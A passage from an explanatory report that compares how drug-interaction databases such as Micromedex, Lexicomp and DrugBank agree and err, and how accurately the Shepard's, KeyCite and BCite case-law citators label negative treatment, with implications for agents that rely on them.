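| Baclofen (a muscle relaxant) and ibuprofen | 15 | Severe | Not listed | Mild |
| Ibuprofen and methylprednisolone (a steroid) | 14 | Severe | Moderate | Not listed |
| Amlodipine (for blood pressure) and simvastatin | 6 | Mild | Severe | Moderate |

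Stockley's is the strictest of the three overall, but it gave amlodipine with simvastatin its lowest grade, while Drugs.com gave the same pair its highest. No fixed conversion between the two scales fits both this pair and the other rows.

One woman in the study took only four medicines: the antidepressant citalopram, the multiple sclerosis drug mitoxantrone, ondansetron for nausea and solifenacin for an overactive bladder. Stockley's rated all six possible pairs severe. Drugs.com and MediQ had no entry for any of the three pairs that include mitoxantrone. All three databases rated citalopram with ondansetron severe, so an agent would have raised a warning with any of them. But depending on the database, a pharmacist might have changed one medicine or reconsidered the whole list.

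MediQ shows whether its editors found no interaction between two drugs or have not yet assessed the pair. Hecker and colleagues treated both as "no known interaction" to simplify the comparison, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from pairs that MediQ's editors had not assessed.

A missed interaction is riskier for patients on anticoagulants, because too much of the drug can cause serious bleeding and too little can allow a clot. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* covers 130 prescriptions from a public hospital in the United Arab Emirates, with an average of nine medicines each. Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com together listed 1,143 distinct pairs of potentially interacting drugs. All three databases listed 107 of these pairs (9.4%), while 70% appeared in only one.

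The widely differing shares of "major" ratings given earlier cover only those 107 pairs, so the databases differed that much even after the researchers had set aside the 1,036 pairs that not all three listed. All three gave the same grade to 39 of the 107, rating 29 moderate and 10 major. They all rated the epilepsy drug carbamazepine with the anticoagulant rivaroxaban as major and advised against the combination. For the cholesterol drug atorvastatin with the anticoagulant dabigatran, Micromedex gave a major rating and advised avoiding the combination, while the other two gave a minor rating and advised no action.

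The way researchers match scales can change these results. *Potential drug-drug interaction risks of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in outpatients*, an analysis of 3,476 prescriptions, used Lexicomp's action letters instead of its severity words, matching D to Micromedex's "major" and C to "moderate". In the anticoagulant study, Lexicomp rated aspirin with the anticoagulant apixaban as major but advised only monitoring, which corresponds to a C. That entry would agree with Micromedex's "major" if matched by severity word but disagree if matched by action letter.

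*Variability in Drug-Drug Interaction Databases and Its Implications for Clinical Decision Support*, a May 2026 conference abstract by More, Joshi and Chawla, extends the comparison to five databases. The researchers identified 185 interacting pairs in the prescriptions of 80 patients at an Indian hospital. Micromedex detected 73 of them, UpToDate 85 and Medscape 56. Two checkers abbreviated as DBIC and DDIC, apparently those of DrugBank and Drugs.com, detected 105 and 78. No database detected more than 57% of the pairs. An expert review concluded that a clinician who relied on one database could miss clinically significant interactions, but the abstract does not give the number of such interactions. It also reports "severity consistency" of between 27% and 63%, which is hard to interpret because the researchers did not explain what each rating had to match.

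Agreement seems to be worst where the evidence is thinnest. In *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, a Vietnamese study of patients who combined herbal remedies with prescribed medicines, all four databases identified only 1.7% of 120 pairs, and 86.7% appeared in just one. For conventional medicines, the results line up as follows:

| Databases and medicines compared | Pairs in at least one | In only one | In all |
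|---|---|---|---|
| Four US references, top grade only | 406 | 72% | 2% |
| FDB, Micromedex, Multum: all products | 8.6 million | 79% | 5% |
| BNF, Thesaurus, Micromedex: all ingredients | 121,351 | 78% | 6% |
| BNF, Thesaurus, Micromedex: shared ingredients | 44,719 | 56% | 16% |
| Stockley's, Drugs.com, MediQ: multiple sclerosis patients | 1,684 | 53% | 19% |
| Micromedex, Lexicomp, Drugs.com: anticoagulant patients | 1,143 | 70% | 9% |

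Comparing only medicines that every database covers, or that patients actually take, raises agreement considerably in some cases. Even so, each set of databases in the table agreed on less than a fifth of the pairs.

### Agreement on the interactions that matter most

These overlaps would be less worrying if the pairs outside them were mostly mild or doubtful and the databases agreed about the dangerous ones. Fung and colleagues found some support for this. The three databases they compared agreed more often than not on the severity of the pairs they had in common, especially for contraindicated pairs, and the researchers concluded that earlier studies had exaggerated the variation between databases.

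A Bangkok study, *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications*, found a similar pattern when it checked 84 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Micromedex listed 724 interacting pairs and Drugs.com listed 1,122, for a combined total of 1,285. This means 561 pairs must appear in both databases, which gave the same severity to 481 of them, or 86%. The paper reports only 37% agreement because it counted every pair missing from one database as a difference in severity.

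The 86% agreement may be partly due to Drugs.com drawing on Micromedex. The two agreed less in the anticoagulant study, where Micromedex rated nearly three times as many of the shared pairs as major as Drugs.com did. The choice of drugs evidently makes a large difference, and perhaps the year does too.

Kontsioti and colleagues tested the idea most directly. They counted as critical any interaction that the BNF rated severe, that Thesaurus rated contraindicated or not recommended, or that Micromedex rated contraindicated or major. Their counts give the share of each database's pairs that the other two also listed, at any grade:

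| Database | Pairs it rated critical | Its other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BNF | 24% | 10% |
| Thesaurus | 23% | 15% |
| Micromedex | 12% | 7% |

The databases share critical interactions more often, and for the BNF more than twice as often. But about three-quarters of the pairs that the BNF rated severe were missing from at least one of the other databases. In some cases the drug itself was missing.

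The databases agree even less often on which interactions are critical. Roughly 64,000 drug pairs were rated critical in at least one of the three databases, and 1,768 of them, or about 3%, were rated critical in all three. Much of this disagreement comes from Micromedex's very broad "major" grade, because pairs with that grade made up most of the 64,000. Among the 6,970 pairs listed in all three databases, 25% were rated critical in all three.

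The patient studies give similar results. Hecker and colleagues found 336 pairs that at least one database rated severe. All three databases rated only six of these severe, and all six involved citalopram. An Australian hospital made a similar comparison when deciding which interaction alerts to switch on in its prescribing system. In *Evaluation of Clinical Relevance of Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts Prior to Implementation* (2018), researchers entered the medicines of 78 patients into the system, which uses MIMS as its built-in reference, and obtained 147 severe alerts from 45 different pairs. They looked up the 45 pairs in Stockley's, Micromedex and YouScript. All four references rated only eight of the pairs severe, and these eight accounted for 15 of the 147 alerts. The pair that triggered the most alerts, the painkiller oxycodone with a tablet that combines oxycodone and naloxone, was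 rated severe only by MIMS.

A dangerous interaction is more likely than a trivial one to appear in several databases. This is much weaker evidence that the top severity grade is reliable, and that grade is the part of an entry developers are most likely to use when they write a rule for holding an order.

### Alerts on a real prescription

Fung and colleagues also ran their three databases on a set of prescriptions to simulate what a prescriber would see. For every 1,000 prescriptions, FDB would have raised 25 alerts, Multum 84 and Micromedex 145. A clinic that handles 200 prescriptions a day would get about 5, 17 or 29 alerts, depending only on which database it had bought.

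Micromedex raised far more alerts than Multum despite listing slightly fewer pairs, so it must have listed more of the pairs that doctors commonly prescribe together. All three databases covered at least 99.8% of the alerts that a US government list of critical interactions would have raised, so almost all the extra alerts from Micromedex concerned interactions outside that list. Some may have been worth raising, but the simulation could not show how many.

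Peters and colleagues ran a similar test with DrugBank and NDF-RT on 35.5 million pairs of medicines that doctors had prescribed together. DrugBank flagged 1,170,693 pairs and NDF-RT flagged 808,285, of which 382,833 were the same. The two databases matched on about 97% of the prescribed pairs, mostly because neither flagged anything. Of the pairs that at least one database flagged, only 24% were flagged by both.

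For an agent that checks real prescriptions, the anticoagulant study is the most useful because it shows both how many prescriptions each database flagged and how serious the warnings were. Micromedex found at least one interaction in 110 of the 130 prescriptions, Lexicomp in 114 and Drugs.com in 115, so an agent that held every order with a listed interaction would hold most of them whichever database it used. The choice of database matters much more if the agent holds only orders with major interactions. Counting repeats of the same pair in different patients, Micromedex gave 343 major warnings, Drugs.com 114 and Lexicomp 64. Yet Micromedex gave the fewest warnings in total, so a developer who compared the databases by that total would have expected it to give the fewest major warnings too.

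These patients were taking many medicines at one hospital, so the number of warnings per prescription would be much lower in an ordinary clinic. The gap between the databases looks less unusual. In the anticoagulant study, the database with the most major warnings gave more than five times as many as the one with the fewest, close to the ratio between Micromedex and FDB in the 2017 simulation.

Too many warnings are also a problem. The Australian researchers cite evidence that prescribers start to ignore alerts once there are only 20 per 1,000 orders, fewer than any of the three American databases would have produced. An agent does not tire of alerts, but a pharmacist will if the agent refers every held order to them. If the agent is allowed to clear warnings itself, its developers must tell it which ones to clear, which means relying on the severity ratings again.

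An agent also needs to know how to manage an interaction, but this advice is sometimes missing and often differs between databases. Kontsioti and colleagues found no management advice in the BNF for 56% of the 6,970 pairs that all three of their databases listed. In the anticoagulant study, the three databases gave the same category of advice for 35 of the 107 shared pairs, usually to monitor the patient, and kappa for advice overall was 0.06. A language model that receives a severity rating without advice may fill the gap from its training data, which grounding was meant to prevent.

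The Australian hospital got better agreement when it asked about specific patients instead of drug pairs in general. It gave five specialists the case histories of six patients, 13 severe alerts that the patients' medicines would have triggered, and the ratings from all four references. After an open discussion, at least four of the five specialists agreed on what to do about 12 of the alerts. They recommended dropping three and keeping nine, including four only in certain circumstances.

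Thirteen alerts is a small sample, and the panelists may have agreed partly for social reasons, since they discussed the cases together. But the reasons they gave were specific. For example, enoxaparin with warfarin worried them only when the patient's INR, a blood test of how slowly the blood clots, was already high. An agent with access to the patient's record could check the INR before deciding whether to hold the order, but a "severe" rating alone would not prompt it to.

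## How often drug interaction databases are wrong

Researchers usually check database entries against the judgment of specialists who have reviewed the available evidence, because few would run a trial that gives patients a combination they expect to be dangerous. A database's accuracy score therefore depends heavily on who the specialists were and which drug pairs they reviewed.

### The lists that researchers test against

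The best-known list exists because the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) wanted every electronic health record to warn about the same critical interactions. *High-priority drug-drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues, 2012) reports that the panel that wrote the list agreed on 15 interactions. The panel's members came from drug database publishers, makers of health record systems, academic medical centres with their own databases, and agencies involved in regulating medicines. Many of the 15 interactions concern groups of drugs, such as triptans (migraine medicines) with monoamine oxidase inhibitors, so the list expands to the 360 individual pairs that Peters and colleagues used.

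The ONC list is a lenient test of databases, and ONC did not design it for that purpose. Database publishers sat on the panel, which considered, among other things, how severely existing databases rated each candidate. An interaction that every database had missed would have had little chance of making the list.

The ONC list also covers very little of what doctors prescribe. Peters and colleagues looked for its 360 drug pairs in a year of prescriptions from the Washington, D.C., area and found only 88. Those 88 came up 26,672 times, while the pairs listed in DrugBank came up about 1.17 million times. Nearly all the warnings a database produces in practice therefore concern pairs that the ONC list can't be used to check.

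Other researchers write their own lists. Patel and Beckett, in *Evaluation of resources for analyzing drug interactions* (2016), collected 218 candidate interactions from review articles, a practice report and a textbook. They asked three reviewers, including a community pharmacist and a drug information specialist, to mark the common or clinically relevant ones, and kept 100. They avoided consulting the databases they were about to test, so their list is more independent than ONC's. But the reviewers were asked to spend only 30 to 60 minutes on it, and database editors are most likely to know already about interactions found in textbooks and review articles.

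Local experts also often differ over which interactions are critical, depending on their expertise and role, as Phansalkar and colleagues noted in their 2013 paper on criteria for critical interactions. A panel of psychiatrists and a panel of heart specialists would probably write different lists, so the same database could do well against one and badly against the other.

### Pairs and alerts

Commercial databases' lead over public ones on the ONC list is smaller than it looks from the scores given earlier, because one study counted alerts and the other counted drug pairs. FDB, Micromedex and Multum covered at least 99.8% of the list's alerts in the simulation by Fung and colleagues. In the other study, DrugBank and NDF-RT contained fewer than 60% of the list's pairs.

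Suppose a list contains two drug pairs, and doctors prescribe the first 998 times and the second twice. A database that has only the first pair covers 50% of the list but 99.8% of the alerts. Multum shows the same effect. When Peters and colleagues checked it through the Drugs.com website, it had 328 of the 360 pairs, or 91%. The two studies used different versions of Multum and accessed it differently, but most of the gap probably comes from Multum missing pairs that doctors rarely prescribe.

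The share of alerts better indicates how many patients in an average clinic would go without a warning, but the share of drug pairs matters more for a patient who takes one of the rare combinations.

Counting by prescription can also make a single omission look very large. Amlodipine with simvastatin was the most common flagged combination in the Washington data, with 76,980 occurrences. NDF-RT listed it but DrugBank did not, and that one entry produced almost a tenth of NDF-RT's warnings.

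An agent that acts only on severity ratings can miss a critical interaction even when the database lists it. Multum rated 302 of its 328 matching pairs major and the other 26 moderate. An agent that held orders only for major interactions would therefore stop 84% of the ONC pairs, although the panel considered all of them critical.

The public sources, DrugBank and NDF-RT, covered some drugs better than others. Both included all five pairs of the HIV drug atazanavir with a common group of stomach-acid medicines. The list names 23 medicines that should not be given with the cancer drug irinotecan, and DrugBank had five of them while NDF-RT had one. Neither source included the pair of the antidepressant milnacipran and selegiline, a monoamine oxidase inhibitor.

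These gaps mattered because other software relied on the data. Several medication apps got NDF-RT's interactions through a free interface offered by the US National Library of Medicine. When NDF-RT stopped providing interactions in November 2014, the library's team switched the interface to DrugBank. Peters and colleagues, who worked on the interface, called the switch "far from ideal" because their study had not established that either source was accurate. DrugBank also had no severity ratings, so any app that used them to decide when to warn people would have lost them.

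### How the choice of drug pairs changes the score

Beckett, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested seven references on interactions between medicines and drugs of abuse such as cannabis, cocaine and heroin. They took candidates from review articles and a textbook, had a neuropharmacologist and a psychiatric pharmacist check them, and arrived at 159 pairs. Patel and Beckett had tested the same seven references on their 100 common interactions, 18 of which involved dietary supplements. The table shows the share of pairs for which each reference had an entry.

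| Reference | 100 common interactions (Patel and Beckett) | 159 interactions with drugs of abuse (Beckett and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicomp | 97% | 43.4% |
| Clinical Pharmacology | 97% | 42.8% |
| Micromedex | 93% | 17.6% |
| Stockley's | 85% | 42.8% |
| Facts & Comparisons | 80% | 15.1% |
| *Drug Interaction Facts* (book) | 79% | 4.4% |
| *Drug Interactions Analysis and Management* (book) | 67% | 0.6% |

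The two studies tested different kinds of interactions. Patel and Beckett's reviewers chose interactions that pharmacists see often, which publishers make sure to cover. The later study covered a subject that some publishers may hardly try to cover, because their editors concentrate on prescription medicines. The references had not become worse in four years, and both studies used the same editions of the two books.

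The low score on drugs of abuse still reflects a gap in coverage. An interaction can harm a patient who uses cocaine whether or not the publisher meant to cover the drug, and an agent that gets no result from Micromedex learns almost nothing about that patient's risk. However, the 17.6% does not mean that Micromedex is wrong 82% of the time.

Scoring rules matter as much as the choice of pairs. Shariff, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Consistency of Drug-Drug Interaction-Related Information Across Various Drug Information Resources*, checked eight references on 50 drug pairs that are common in the United Arab Emirates. They gave a reference credit for a pair whether it listed an interaction or treated the pair as not interacting. Under that rule, *Drug Interactions Analysis and Management* scored 98%, although it listed an interaction for only 17 of the 50 pairs. The same 2014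 edition of that book has therefore scored 98%, 67% and 0.6% in three published tests.

Some studies treat the rating given by most databases as the right answer. Beckett and colleagues counted how often each reference gave the same severity rating as most of the others, and Clinical Pharmacology ranked first with 87%. It ranked last in the earlier study, with 35%, when consistency was judged more broadly. A reference can go from last to first in these rankings without anyone having shown whether any of its entries is correct.

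Shariff and colleagues compared drug references' entries on taking captopril, a blood pressure medicine, with digoxin, a heart drug with a small margin between a helpful dose and a toxic one. Five references warned of raised digoxin levels and three reported no interaction. They concluded that anyone relying on those three could put a patient at risk. They may be right, but they compared the references with one another and did not review the clinical evidence, so their data can't show which references are correct.

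Researchers have not agreed on a reference list for testing databases on HIV drugs. In *Antiretroviral drug–drug interactions* (2022), Drwiega, Badowski and Michienzi used six databases to check 16 HIV treatments for interactions with 100 of the most prescribed medicines in the United States, a total of 1,520 pairs. Two of the databases specialise in HIV.

| Database | Pairs flagged, out of 1,520 |
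|---|---|
| Epocrates | 283 |
| University of Liverpool (HIV specialist) | 280 |
| Clinical Pharmacology | 276 |
| University of Toronto (HIV specialist) | 274 |
| Lexicomp | 271 |
| Micromedex | 211 |

Five of the six totals are within 12 pairs of one another, but this doesn't show that the databases agree, because Drwiega and colleagues counted the flags without checking whether they fell on the same pairs. Two databases can each flag 275 pairs while having few in common. The totals do prove that Epocrates and Micromedex differ on at least 72 pairs, or 4.7%. If each pair either does or does not deserve a flag, the average error rate of these two databases is at least 2.4%. The true figure could be much higher, and we can't tell from the study whether Micromedex omits real interactions or the other five list doubtful ones.

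### Mistakes in the entry itself

A drug interaction database can give a wrong answer because an entry is wrong or out of date, or because of a fault in the software that displays it. Most of the tests above check only for missing interactions, which are one kind of mistake in an entry.

Databases also contain warnings that should not be there. Pharmacy Times' *Customization of Drug Interaction Software* (2011) describes a hospital study that identified more than 1,100 potential interactions. One was between atorvastatin and clopidogrel, a drug that prevents clots, although earlier research had shown that the two do not interact. Another was between aspirin and clopidogrel, which doctors deliberately combine for most patients who take clopidogrel. A warning about that combination may be accurate, but it's rarely useful.

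*Computerized Drug-Interaction Alerts* (Pharmacy Times, 2004) suggests how false entries arise. Some programs warned about whole drug classes, the problem seen earlier with imatinib, and some relied on published reports that nobody with the right expertise had evaluated. A report of one patient falling ill after taking two drugs can thus become a permanent warning against combining them, or any drugs in their classes.

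Kontsioti and colleagues' suspicion that fear of lawsuits leads publishers to list too many interactions has some support. Malone (2023), in the final report of a US government-funded project, blames liability concerns for the failure of most commercial databases and record systems to provide meaningful alerts. Off-the-shelf systems generally check only whether a patient is on both drugs, and Malone writes that the resulting alerts are inappropriate more often than not. If so, the databases probably contain many more needless warnings than dangerous omissions, yet researchers have mostly tested for omissions, the mistake publishers try hardest to avoid.

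### Entries that are out of date

An entry can be correct when an editor writes it and wrong a few years later, because the drug has left the market or a new trial has shown that the risk is larger or smaller than previously thought. DrugBank's July 2014 release still contained interactions for cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that left the US market in 2001. Outdated entries like these do little harm, but it is dangerous when a new warning has not yet reached the database.

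Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long that takes. A simple study could take the dates on which regulators added interaction warnings to drug labels and find the first release of each database that included them. Until then, the publishers' update schedules are the only guide, and they show only the minimum delay. If a publisher releases interaction data every three months, as Micromedex did according to the 2015 comparison mentioned earlier, a warning issued at a random moment waits six weeks on average for the next release, even if the editors write the entry the same day.

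The customer's software can add to the delay if it runs on a stored copy of the database. *Assessment tool for pharmacy drug-drug interaction software* (Warholak, Hines and Saverno, 2011) advised pharmacies to make sure that their databases are updated frequently, which suggests that some pharmacies were not doing this. An agent that queries the publisher's server directly could avoid this second delay if the publisher keeps the server current, but it would still have to wait for the editors' updates.

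### Between the entry and the user

A database can contain a correct, current entry that never reaches the person who needs it. *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records* describes visits to 13 American health care organisations to test 19 systems with simulated orders. Only 69% of the tested pairs from the ONC list produced an alert. The commercial databases behind such systems cover nearly all the alerts on that list, so much of the shortfall probably arose after the hospitals bought the data. Some hospitals may have switched off alerts deliberately, and the 69% figure does not separate those decisions from faults.

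Pharmacy software has similar problems. For *Ability of pharmacy clinical decision-support software to alert users* (2011), Saverno, Hines and colleagues visited 64 Arizona pharmacies between December 2008 and November 2009 and entered prescriptions at each for the same fictitious patient, who took 18 medicines. They scored the software on 19 drug pairs, of which 13 had clinically significant interactions and six were harmless.

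Only 18 pharmacies (28%) had software that got all 19 drug pairs right. The median sensitivity was 0.85, so typical software caught 11 of the 13 interactions, and the worst caught three. No system raised more than one false alarm on the six harmless pairs, but six pairs are far too few to show how often the software would raise needless alerts on real prescriptions.

The median negative predictive value, the share of unflagged drug pairs that were safe, was 0.75, so about one unflagged pair in four was dangerous. That rate depends on the unusual patient, for whom most of the 19 pairs did interact. If only one pair in 100 interacted, software with the same sensitivity would be wrong about roughly one unflagged pair in 650. An agent that treats the lack of an alert as clearance is therefore much safer with ordinary prescriptions than with a patient on many risky drugs, who needs the check most.

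Saverno and colleagues could see only whether an alert appeared, so they could not tell whether the database, the pharmacy's settings or the software was at fault. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traces the causes of several failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where the researchers had access to the source code and alert logs.

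One failure involved amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can damage the thyroid. The hospital's system reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for a year and had no recent test. In November 2009, someone changed the system's code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099, but the reminder still checked for 40.

The effect wasn't visible at first because patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so their doctors still got reminders. New patients had the new code, but the rule would not have applied to them until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of reminders slowly declined as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013, one of the researchers was demonstrating the feature when it failed to appear for several test patients. The team fixed it the next day. They estimated that the system had missed 9,774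 reminders, about 29% of those it should have given, though many of these would have been repeats for the same patient.

This reminder was for a blood test, but an interaction check also finds its entries by code, so a changed code could disable it in the same way. NDF-RT had a related weakness. Peters and colleagues had to discard 1,379 of its 10,831 interactions because they could not match the drugs to current RxNorm codes. Some of the codes were obsolete, and many of those belonged to vaccines. Software that searched by current codes would have missed those entries even though they were in the database.

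Another failure at the Boston hospital came from a separate service that supplied the system with the list of drugs in each class. After a server restart, the service began returning an empty list for antiplatelet drugs, the class that includes aspirin. The system then registered no heart patients as taking one and recommended that doctors prescribe them, even to patients already on aspirin. It produced about 69,600 unnecessary alerts in 19 days.

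Users complained about those alerts almost immediately, but nobody noticed the missing amiodarone reminders for more than three years. An accidental edit stopped another reminder, for lead tests in two-year-olds, and the fault lasted 850 days. Faults like these can last for years because users have no reason to notice that a warning is missing.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 physicians in charge of hospital information systems. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction of this kind, and 18 had seen changes to codes or data fields contribute to one. They most often learned of malfunctions from users' reports. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't give a national rate.

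Later work found the same causes elsewhere. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found that updates to code sets were a recurring problem across organisations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) described nine failures involving how a patient takes a medicine. Eye drops and skin creams put little of the drug into the blood, so a rule that treats them like tablets gives false alarms. Other mistakes with routes suppressed alerts that should have appeared.

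### The missing error rate

No published study gives an error rate for a whole commercial database. The tests above each cover between 19 and 1,520 drug pairs, which researchers chose because they were dangerous, common or relevant to one group of patients, so the results can't be extended to the millions of other pairs the commercial databases list.

Specialists could fairly easily estimate the share of needless or wrong entries to within about five percentage points by reviewing 400 entries chosen at random, without knowing how the database had graded them. Omissions are much harder to estimate because most unlisted pairs are harmless. If one unlisted pair in 500 were an interaction worth a warning, a panel would have to review 25,000 pairs to find about 50. Researchers could reduce the work by drawing pairs from real prescriptions, weighted by how often patients take them together, and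 the result would be closer to what an agent's users need to know.

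## How accurate case-law citators are

Every citator entry rests on a court opinion that anyone can read, whereas the evidence behind a drug interaction entry may be thin or missing. A researcher can therefore count a citator's mistakes without convening a panel of specialists. Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, did so in 2018 and found that the three main American citators missed or mislabelled between 33% and 72% of the negative treatments he examined. No later independent study has produced better figures, but people often misread his. What the figures measure depends on how a citator assigns its labels.

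### From opinion to label

A citator publisher's software can detect citations only in opinions the publisher has collected. If a court contradicts an earlier decision without mentioning it, there is no citation to detect.

Someone then has to decide which of the thirty citations amount to treatment. Most are passing references that support a familiar point. The US Supreme Court cites 12 to 15 precedents in a typical opinion and interprets only about a fifth of them, according to the political scientists Spriggs and Hansford in *The U.S. Supreme Court's Incorporation and Interpretation of Precedent*. Shepard's editors look for explicit wording. They record that a court "followed" a case only if the opinion has language showing that the court relied on it, such as a statement that the earlier case "required" the result.

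For each treatment the editor chooses a phrase, and the phrase determines the coloured signal. Shepard's editors choose from a fixed list with published definitions. Kirschenfeld (2016), in *Yellow Flag Fever*, quotes four of them, which come to roughly this:

| Shepard's phrase | What the later opinion does | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled in part by | The same court expressly cancels part of the decision | Red |
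| Questioned by | Doubts that the case still stands because of something that happened in between, such as an overruling | Orange |
| Criticized by | Disagrees with the reasoning or result, perhaps without the power to change the case's standing | Yellow |
| Distinguished by | Finds that the facts differ or that the law applies differently | Yellow |

KeyCite takes its phrases from the language of later opinions, and Kirschenfeld, a law librarian at the University of North Carolina, found no published definitions for them. He counted 57 different phrases among 227 cases with a yellow KeyCite flag. Shepard's was much more uniform, using only five phrases for the 57 cases it marked with a yellow or orange signal in a smaller set. Three of those phrases accounted for 55 of the cases.

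A phrase close to the judge's own words may capture the opinion better. But a reader can't look up how "declined to follow" differs from "disagreed with" or "rejected", and nobody outside the company can be certain when an editor has used one wrongly. A developer who wants an agent to handle each phrase differently would have to invent the definitions.

### Two labels for the same opinion

Kirschenfeld's sample came from Fastcase, a smaller legal research company where he had worked for a summer. Its program, Bad Law Bot, searched opinions for the standard phrases that American lawyers use to report that a case has lost authority. From the cases the program picked out, he took 116 that had a yellow flag in KeyCite. In all of them, KeyCite's negative treatment came from unrelated lawsuits, not from an appeal in the same one. For each case, he compared the later opinion that KeyCite ranked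 as most negative with the one at the top of Shepard's list. The two matched in 31 of the 116 cases.

Kirschenfeld warns against reading this as a measure of reliability. He had left out appeals in the same lawsuit, where he expected the citators to agree most. Only KeyCite names a most negative case, so for Shepard's he took the first result in the most serious category. He also doubted that lawyers look only at the top entry. Two citators that listed the same ten opinions in different orders could fail his test.

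The 31 matches are more useful because both citators described the same treatment of the same case. They used identical phrases for 12, all "distinguished by", and nearly identical phrases for two more. Kirschenfeld read the opinions for the other 17 and judged whether each phrase was accurate. Shepard's was accurate in 11 and KeyCite in nine. Both were accurate in five, and neither was in two.

*Brandenburger v. Thompson*, a 1974 appeals decision, shows why the choice of phrase matters. It was one of several decisions that let courts award legal fees to people who sued to enforce important public policies. The Supreme Court later rejected that theory in another case, and a trial judge in Ohio listed *Brandenburger* among the decisions that had relied on it. KeyCite's label for the Ohio opinion was "disagreed with by". The label in Shepard's was "questioned by", which fits Shepard's own definition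 of the phrase exactly. A lawyer who relied on KeyCite's label would have thought that one trial judge in another region disagreed with the decision, when the Supreme Court had removed its basis.

In another example, *Mulhall v. Advance Security*, both citators gave a yellow signal, with "declined to follow by" in KeyCite and "criticized by" in Shepard's. Bad Law Bot, using a simple phrase search, found a later opinion noting that an appeals court had overruled *Mulhall* "on other grounds" in 2003. Neither leading citator's signal reflected the overruling. It was on a different point, so it might not matter to a lawyer citing the case for its main holding.

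The sample is tiny, and Kirschenfeld says it does not settle which citator is better. He did the judging alone, and because KeyCite published no definitions, he wrote them himself with the help of two dictionaries. The article began as the winning entry in a student competition that LexisNexis co-sponsored, though its conclusions are unfavorable to both companies. In a further 19 cases he checked only Shepard's, and found its phrase accurate in 14.

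### Hellyer's 357 citing relationships

Hellyer started from cases instead of flags. He took the 73 decisions that the federal appeals court in San Francisco published in January 1984, leaving later courts more than thirty years to cite them. He looked them up in Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite and collected the 357 citing relationships that at least one citator labelled negative. Then he read the later opinions and judged for himself how they treated the earlier decisions. Filevine, which sells a rival citator, quotes his findings at length in its *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026).

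All three citators labeled the treatment as negative in only 53 of the 357 relationships. Their labels for the type of negative treatment matched in substance in 40 of the 357, or 11%.

Hellyer's own readings gave failure rates of 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. A failure could be a relationship that the citator left out, labelled positive or neutral, or labelled negative but described wrongly, according to Legaltech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026).

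Much of this result does not depend on Hellyer's judgement. In 304 of the 357 relationships, at least one citator recorded negative treatment and at least one did not. If each question has a true yes-or-no answer, the minimum derived earlier applies, and the average error rate is at least 304/357 ÷ 3, or 28%. Hellyer's three failure rates have a higher average, 48%, partly because the minimum assumes that only one citator is wrong each time and partly because Hellyer also counted wrong descriptions.

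Some of these questions may have no single answer. Hellyer marked certain relationships as ambiguous, meaning that reasonable lawyers could differ about them. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reused his annotations but removed the 28 ambiguous relationships, leaving 329. Even if all 28 came from the 304 without unanimity, the minimum would still be 28% (276/329 ÷ 3).

Demir and Canbaz obtained the full text of the later opinion for 239 of the relationships, and Hellyer had judged only ten of these to be neutral. So when a citator gave a warning, the later opinion had nearly always treated the earlier case negatively in some way. The errors were usually missing warnings or wrong descriptions of the treatment. Interaction databases seem to have the opposite problem, with many more needless warnings than dangerous omissions.

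Most of the treatments were mild. "Distinguished by" was an acceptable label for 132 of the 239, and only 30 involved a later court overruling or reversing the case or recognising that another court had done so. The 33% therefore doesn't mean that Shepard's misses one overruling in three.

Some errors were serious, though. Hellyer's sample included four cases that the Supreme Court later overruled. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, all three citators mislabelled at least one of these overrulings, and one mislabelled three. Four cases are too few to rank the citators, and Hellyer found their order less clear for the most serious errors than for errors overall. The omissions tended to involve unpublished opinions, which may matter less to lawyers. All three citators were worse at interpreting opinions than at finding them.

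### Failure rates and the share of correct entries

The start-up Midpage advertises its own AI-powered citator in *Future Citators* and asks in a heading whether the industry's gold standards are "Right 66% Of The Time". Hellyer's study can't show whether they are, because he looked only at relationships that at least one citator had flagged.

Suppose later courts cite a group of cases 1,000 times, and 60 of those citations are negative. A citator that misses or mislabels 20 of the 60 and handles the other 940 correctly has a failure rate of 33% on Hellyer's measure, but 98% of its entries are right. A lawyer should care more about the 33%, since the purpose of a citator is to find the negative citations. But reading Hellyer's figure as the chance that any given entry is wrong would overstate that chance by a factor of about 17 in this example.

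The study's sample also left out any negative treatment that all three citators missed, just as comparing DrugBank with NDF-RT could not reveal the 88 dangerous drug pairs that both lacked. Each such omission would count as a failure for all three, so the true failure rates on negative treatment are at least as high as Hellyer's and probably higher. To measure the difference, he would have had to read every opinion that cited the 73 decisions.

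Hellyer counted relationships, but a lawyer first sees one signal for the whole case. If three later courts have criticised a decision and the citator misses one of them, the yellow signal still appears. If a citator failed on a third of negative relationships at random, it would fail on all three in only one of 27 such cases. The failures are not random, though, because one wrong label can lead to others.

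### How one wrong label leads to others

Hellyer traced this in cases the Supreme Court overruled, where mistakes about the overruling led to mistakes about other citing relationships. In a hypothetical example, the Supreme Court overrules a 1984 decision, but an editor records the treatment as "distinguished". Some years later, a trial judge declines to rely on the 1984 decision and cites the Supreme Court's opinion as the reason.

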